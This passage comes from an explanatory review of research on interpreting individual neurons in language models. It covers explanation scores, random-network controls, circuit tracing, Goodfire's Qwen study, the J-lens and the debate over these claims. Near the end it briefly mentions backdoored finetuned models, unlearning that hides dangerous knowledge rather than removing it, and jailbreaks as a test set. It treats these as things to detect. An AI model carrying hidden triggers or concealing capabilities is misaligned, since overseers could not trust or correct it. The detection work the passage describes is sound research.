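A newer simulator alone also raised scores only modestly. In Chen's test on GPT-2 XL, the commercial model Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 with the same explanations. About 0.027 of that gain came from predicting which excerpts activated the neuron more, and 0.010 from locating the activating tokens within them. Jev is a small, specialized system, so a current frontier model might do better.

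### Neurons compared with autoencoder units

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write and to score explanations, for neurons and for sparse autoencoder units alike. To make the neurons sparser, they counted only the 32 or 256 most active ones on each token. The table gives median scores, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Explained units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder with 131,000 units | 0.76 | 0.74 |
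| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder with 16,000 units | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoder with 262,000 units | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The explainer could describe some units inside these models, so a generally weak explainer can't account for the neurons' low scores. Llama's neurons scored no better than an untrained autoencoder.

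This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who got good scores for neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The most likely reason is the choice of passages. Choi and colleagues scored mostly on each neuron's strongest activations, whereas Paulo and colleagues gave weak and strong ones equal weight. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to many others would score well on the first test and badly on the second. Paulo and colleagues also told their explainer to be concise and not to list possible explanations, which makes it harder to describe neurons that respond to several things.

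Neurons can be useful for tracing what a model computes even if their descriptions score low. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a test of subject-verb agreement.

### Good scores from random networks

High scores can also mislead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 units from each autoencoder.

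In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because even an untrained network usually gives a word the same starting vector each time, which lets an autoencoder find units that respond to that word. An explanation such as "the word 'buffer'" is then easy to write and to score.

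The researchers found support for this by measuring how widely each unit's activity spread across tokens. In the random networks, units tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. The explanation scores didn't capture this difference, so a high score shows that a unit is predictable from the text, but not that the network learned anything.

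In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. Autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some measures do pass this kind of check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares units in an image model with existing human labels for the images. Its scores dropped sharply for untrained autoencoders and random activations, while another common measure hardly changed.

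A scoring test can also contain clues to the correct answers. In stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small, Chen found that incorrectly marked examples had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given the number in the incorrect examples, was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that read the explanations. When Chen removed this clue, the score from the only original scoring model still available hardly changed, so that model had probably not relied on it.

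Heap and colleagues' experiment also, unusually, applied one method to several sizes of the same model family. The scores rose with size in both the random and the trained networks. The researchers suspect this is because the autoencoders grew with the models, so each unit had less to cover. Explanation scores can therefore change with model size even when what the models have learned doesn't. OpenAI's scores fell with size instead, and nobody appears to have run the same random-network control on ordinary neurons.

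### Faults that could grow with size

A flaw in the explanation method that affects all models equally lowers every score but doesn't make scores fall as models grow. Suppose a perfect method would give neurons an average score of 0.5 in both a small and a large model, and the actual method achieves 30% of that. Both models then score 0.15. For the large model to score 0.10, either the method must achieve only 20% of the best possible score there, or the best possible score must be lower, at about 0.33.

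A better method can tell these cases apart. If it captured 60% in both models, the scores would be 0.30 and 0.20 if the neurons differ, but 0.30 in both if only the old method's weakness caused the gap. Huang and colleagues tested only one model, so the faults they exposed don't show which case is true.

The most plausible fault of this kind involves near-silent neurons. If a neuron hardly fires in the available text, its top excerpts show little of what it does, and its score will be close to zero. If the other neurons average 0.20, the model's average falls to 0.18 when 10% of its neurons are near-silent and to 0.12 when 40% are. In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 40% of neurons are inactive, but researchers would need to run the same explanation test on the smaller OPT models to see how this affects scores.

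Autoencoder units offer indirect evidence. To find about 250 active units, van der Ben and colleagues sampled 300 candidates from Pythia-160M but 2,000 from Apertus-8B, because the larger model's units fired less often. The two autoencoders came from separate training runs, so model size may not be the reason. Paulo and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. With 131,000 units, 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 10% with 16,000 units. On text closer to the training data, the 30% fell to 15%. Larger collections of units thus need more text, and text that better matches the training data.

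Neurons in larger models could also depend on longer context. Foote and colleagues' neuron graphs perform worse in later layers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats this as a failure to explain more complex neurons. If such neurons need a page of text to activate and the explainer sees only a few lines, it can't find what activates them. But in OpenAI's study the subject model also saw only 64 tokens at a time, so nothing outside the excerpt could have activated a neuron. Neurons that need more context would have fired rarely or not at all, so the problem would again be silent neurons.

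Paulo and colleagues varied how much text they gave their explainer. The median detection score was 0.74 with 16 or 32 tokens and 0.70 with 64, so more context didn't help. However, they collected activations from 256-token passages, and they still expect that explaining units that depend on long contexts will require better methods. They tested this on only one model, so the result doesn't show whether such units become more common as models grow.

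The explainer's shrinking advantage over the subject model is a less likely cause. For units in Gemma 2 9B, explanations by Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person had almost the same median fuzzing scores, between 0.75 and 0.76, while those by Llama 8B scored 0.70. An explainer about the same size as the subject therefore did only slightly worse. Choi and colleagues trained a Llama 8B explainer that described neurons in Llama 8B better than their trained GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4 was far larger than GPT-2 XL, so its advantage is unlikely to have become too small.

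A limit on explanation length is harder to classify, because it is the same for every model but matters more for neurons that respond to several unrelated features. If neurons in larger models respond to more such features, scores will fall both because the neurons changed and because the method allows only one phrase.

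## Judging a neuron by its effect on the output

Most explanation scores test whether a phrase predicts when a neuron fires. Researchers can also ask what the neuron contributes when it fires. This question is easier in one respect, because the neuron always adds the same output vector, w_out, scaled by its activation, while the text that activates it can vary widely.

For a neuron in the last layer, the contribution is easy to calculate. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, which is the dot product of the final residual stream and a vector for that token, u. Leaving out the last normalizing step, the neuron changes a token's logit by

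change in logit = activation × (w_out · u)

If w_out · u is 0.5 for "John" and −0.25 for "Mary", an activation of 4 raises the logit of "John" by 2 and lowers that of "Mary" by 1. Raising a logit by 2 multiplies the token's odds relative to any unaffected token by e², or about 7.4.

### Neurons that promote, suppress or sharpen predictions

In their 2024 study of GPT-2, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues calculated this product for every token in the vocabulary. For some neurons, the product is close to zero for nearly all tokens and large for a small set of related ones. When such a neuron fires, it promotes those tokens if the large values are positive and suppresses them if they are negative. Promoting neurons become common after the middle of the network, and suppressing neurons become more numerous in the last few layers.

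A suppressing neuron is useful mainly where the tokens it suppresses would otherwise be likely. The passages that activate it most can therefore look like those for a neuron that promotes the same tokens, and an explanation based only on these passages won't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses them. A gated neuron can do both, promoting a set of tokens when its activation has one sign and suppressing them when it has the other.

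The study also found neurons that hardly favor any token but change how confident the model is. They write a large vector in a direction nearly perpendicular to the token vectors. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so this large addition shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron fires and halves the logits, the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident in its top choice.

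A neuron like this could fire in passages on any topic, wherever the model should be unsure of the next word. A reader looking for a shared topic would call it polysemantic, even though it has one simple effect.

The direct calculation works less well for neurons in earlier layers, because later layers can transform their output. To account for this, researchers can either follow a neuron's effect through the later layers on particular inputs or estimate its typical effect over many inputs.

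### Tracing a circuit

Arora and colleagues followed neurons' effects on particular inputs. Their finding that about 100 neurons can control subject-verb agreement comes from circuit tracing, which looks for a small part of a model that is enough to produce one behavior. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". The behavior to explain is the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". The procedure has four steps:

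1. They run both sentences and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them.
2. They multiply this difference by the slope, meaning how much the logit difference changes per unit of the neuron's activation.
3. They keep the neurons with the highest results and hold all the others at their average activations.
4. They test the smaller circuit on new sentences.

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and the logit difference changes by 0.2 per unit of activation (the slope), the neuron's estimated contribution to the logit difference is 0.4. To find the slopes, Arora and colleagues treat the model as linear around each sentence. For example, they freeze the factor by which Swish multiplies its input. This method, RelP, gets all the slopes from one backward pass, while the older method they compared it with needed ten. They chose neurons using 300 sentence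 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 more.

A good circuit has to pass two checks. Faithfulness measures how much of the behavior survives when only the circuit works normally:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the average logit difference, measured with only the circuit working, with no neurons working, and with the whole model working. If these values are 3.65, 0.5 and 4, faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons held at their average values and the rest of the model working. It should be close to 0. A higher value means that neurons outside the circuit can also produce the behavior. With about 200 neurons, both measures were nearly perfect.

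Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoders because they used the entries of the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of the neurons inside the layer. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and switching to RelP closed the remaining gap.

### Why about 100 neurons are enough

The circuit only has to carry the difference between singular and plural, because holding a neuron at its average preserves what the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The count also leaves out the attention layers, which move information about the subject to the position of the verb. It treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be even lower.

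The small number of neurons is evidence against the idea that the model spreads this distinction thinly over thousands of them, but it isn't evidence that these neurons are monosemantic. A neuron that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural here might do something unrelated in Python code, and the test sentences wouldn't reveal it.

A small set of neurons can still form a complicated circuit. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, selected connections between them, and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

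Their second experiment used questions with a hidden step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons for this question in the instruction-tuned Llama model and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still answered with a state capital, but for a different state. Changing the group for the general concept of a state didn't alter the model's top answer.

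One of the "Austin" neurons had an automated description about words ending in "un". That description came from the kind of activating text Choi and colleagues used, and it does little to explain what the neuron does in this circuit. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those traced, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The example therefore shows that readable neurons can take part in a real computation, but it doesn't show that most of the neurons involved are readable.

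A single neuron sometimes had a large effect. One such neuron had a description about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions by scaling this neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues, who mostly chose GPT-2 XL neurons by their explanation scores, had found no task in which changing one neuron was enough. Choosing neurons by their effect probably explains some of the contrast, though the models and tasks also differ.

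The main results are for one size of Llama. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, but they compared neurons with autoencoders rather than small models with large ones.

### Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire applied a similar idea to individual neurons. For the passages in which a neuron fired, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the passages by these patterns and called each group a mode. Passages about France and Japan could belong to the same mode if the neuron helps the model name a capital in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The rest had a small number of important modes.

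Counting a neuron's jobs by their effect on the output is more lenient than listing its triggers. It merges triggers that look unrelated but serve the same computation, and it gives little weight to a mode that is rare or has little effect. One reported neuron has a dominant mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes, so a strict count gives it two jobs. Giving the tornado mode little weight seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what the neuron usually does, but less so for an auditor looking for rare behavior.

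Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% of its activations and, at the negative pole, the bottom 3%.

If this holds more widely, explanation tests that give weak and strong activations equal weight, as Paulo and colleagues' did, lower neurons' scores for activity that barely affects the model's output. But the 2.9% is an average over tokens, so a few tokens could have large errors. Many other models also need a larger share of their neurons to stay within the same limit, as inneratom-ai found.

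Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Simulated activations reversed 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

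### What the baselines make easy

The 95% figure is for telling activating passages from random text, a test that seldom exposes a description that is too broad. The description "Colorado" is enough to separate a passage about skiing near Denver from a random recipe, but perhaps not from a passage about skiing in Utah. A harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description but don't activate the neuron.

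A judge with 95% accuracy can also raise many false alarms when a neuron fires rarely. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but also flag 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would actually activate the neuron. The real errors may be less evenly divided between the two kinds of passage, but accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show how they are divided.

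The 73% applies only to strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, and it is a share of the damage that could be restored in this test, not of all the damage. If switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and any simulation could restore at most 0.008, recovering 73% would mean restoring about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The 73% figure therefore isn't comparable with OpenAI's ablation scores, which have no such ceiling.

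Having an agent write new text that strongly activates a neuron is a better check that the neuron's description isn't just a summary of old passages. But this tests only whether the described text activates the neuron, so the agent can succeed even if the description leaves out another trigger. The agent can also pack many cues into one passage, which ordinary writers don't do.

These caveats don't refute the results, and the neurons did much better than one would expect if they were too mixed to interpret. But Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Replications by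 groups without a stake in the result would therefore be especially useful.

The study also can't show how neurons change with model size, because it covers only one model. In the October essay, Cammarata mentioned similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and said the companion paper would give more detail, but that paper's main figures are all for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

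### The lens behind the "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic used a lens to estimate what neurons contribute on average, instead of tracing them through each sentence. A lens is loosely anything that turns a model's activations into something a person can partly read, usually a set of token probabilities (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*).

Theirs was the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works. One nudges the residual stream at a given layer, records how the final layer changes, and averages the response over many prompts and token positions. The result is a matrix, J, for that layer. Applied to a neuron, the lens gives

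token scores = U × J × w_out

where U is a table of the token vectors, u. For a neuron in the last layer, J changes nothing, and the formula reduces to the direct calculation. For earlier neurons, J estimates what the later layers will typically make of the output vector. The tokens with the highest scores indicate what the neuron contributes at its positive pole. At the negative pole, the signs are reversed.

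Looking at a neuron's effect on the output can reveal what a description based on its activating text misses. For example, Llama's "John" neuron responds to both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but the description that Choi and colleagues' system wrote from its activating text doesn't mention John.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that the J-lens weights all token positions equally, although some give very noisy readings that corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. Averaging can also hide effects that depend on context. If later layers use a neuron's output to raise the score of "bank" by 2 in half of all contexts and to lower it by 2 in the other half, the lens will show no effect on "bank".

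### Unrelated triggers and a single contribution

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A case would count if the neuron contributed, for example, both "John" and something about vegetables. This finding is compatible with many neurons firing in unrelated contexts, because it concerns a neuron's output rather than its inputs. Many inputs can produce a large activation, but the layer can only multiply that activation by one fixed vector. The "John" neuron, for instance, has two very different triggers but makes a single contribution.

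Suppose two unrelated features share a neuron through superposition, and the first should promote "John" while the second should promote "carrot". The neuron's output vector would need a part for each. Whenever the first feature was present, the neuron would also promote "carrot", and other neurons would have to cancel that effect. If most neurons worked like this, the lens should often find two unrelated concepts in a neuron's output. It rarely does, which is better evidence against heavy superposition than a coherent list of triggers would be.

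Judging a neuron by its effect on the output is not conclusive. A lens that reports tokens can't easily show a contribution that has no corresponding words, such as a change in confidence or a signal that only later neurons use. If a neuron's second contribution is of this kind, the neuron will appear to have only one. A gated neuron could also contribute one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, but never both at once.

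They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This supports the use of the lens, because a description of an output vector would be much less useful if the next few layers used the vector in a completely different way. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so a fact need not be stored in any single neuron, even if each neuron contributes something readable.

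A neuron with a single contribution can still get a low explanation score, because a simulator given the explanation "the next word is 'John'" has to guess where "John" will come next. It is unknown whether larger models have more neurons of this kind, because the 1% is an overall figure, not broken down by model size.

### Neurons as detectors

In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether these readings are useful. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models based on their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. They then used the neurons' activations to detect harmful text, without training on labeled examples. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the task.

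They also steered the models by adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained methods. To find hidden behaviors, they compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, which are behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. They also used neurons to help show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

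These tests are stricter than asking whether a description sounds right, because a neuron with a misleading description would make a poor detector. But a detector needs only a few good neurons, and even a small open model has hundreds of thousands to choose from. The results would therefore be possible even if the typical neuron were uninterpretable.

### The dispute over the Goodfire claims

The best-known objections were to Cammarata's October essay and came before Goodfire's technical paper. *Media Monitor* reports three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it left the big picture of interpretability largely unchanged. Jacob Hilton's objection was that it misleads the public about the state of the field.

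The November studies answer part of Potts's objection by replacing a hunch with measurements, but they do less to answer the rest. Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Arora and colleagues' circuit, which has 100,000 connections, suggests that combinations could be the larger part of the problem. Knowing what every neuron in it contributes might still not explain how the model gets from the subject to the verb.

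Another criticism, made after the technical paper, is about the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that works on familiar text may add nothing to what one could learn by reading the prompt. The post proposes testing the methods on several kinds of unusual text:

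- patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt itself
- strings of random words
- glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

This objection is hard to dismiss, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that the apparent meaning of a unit in BERT could change completely with the source of the text. A neuron's output vector, w_out, is less exposed to the problem because it stays the same whatever the input. But the J-lens averages over a chosen set of prompts, and later layers might use the same vector differently during a jailbreak. Cammarata's 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B has not yet been independently tested, although inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to check it.
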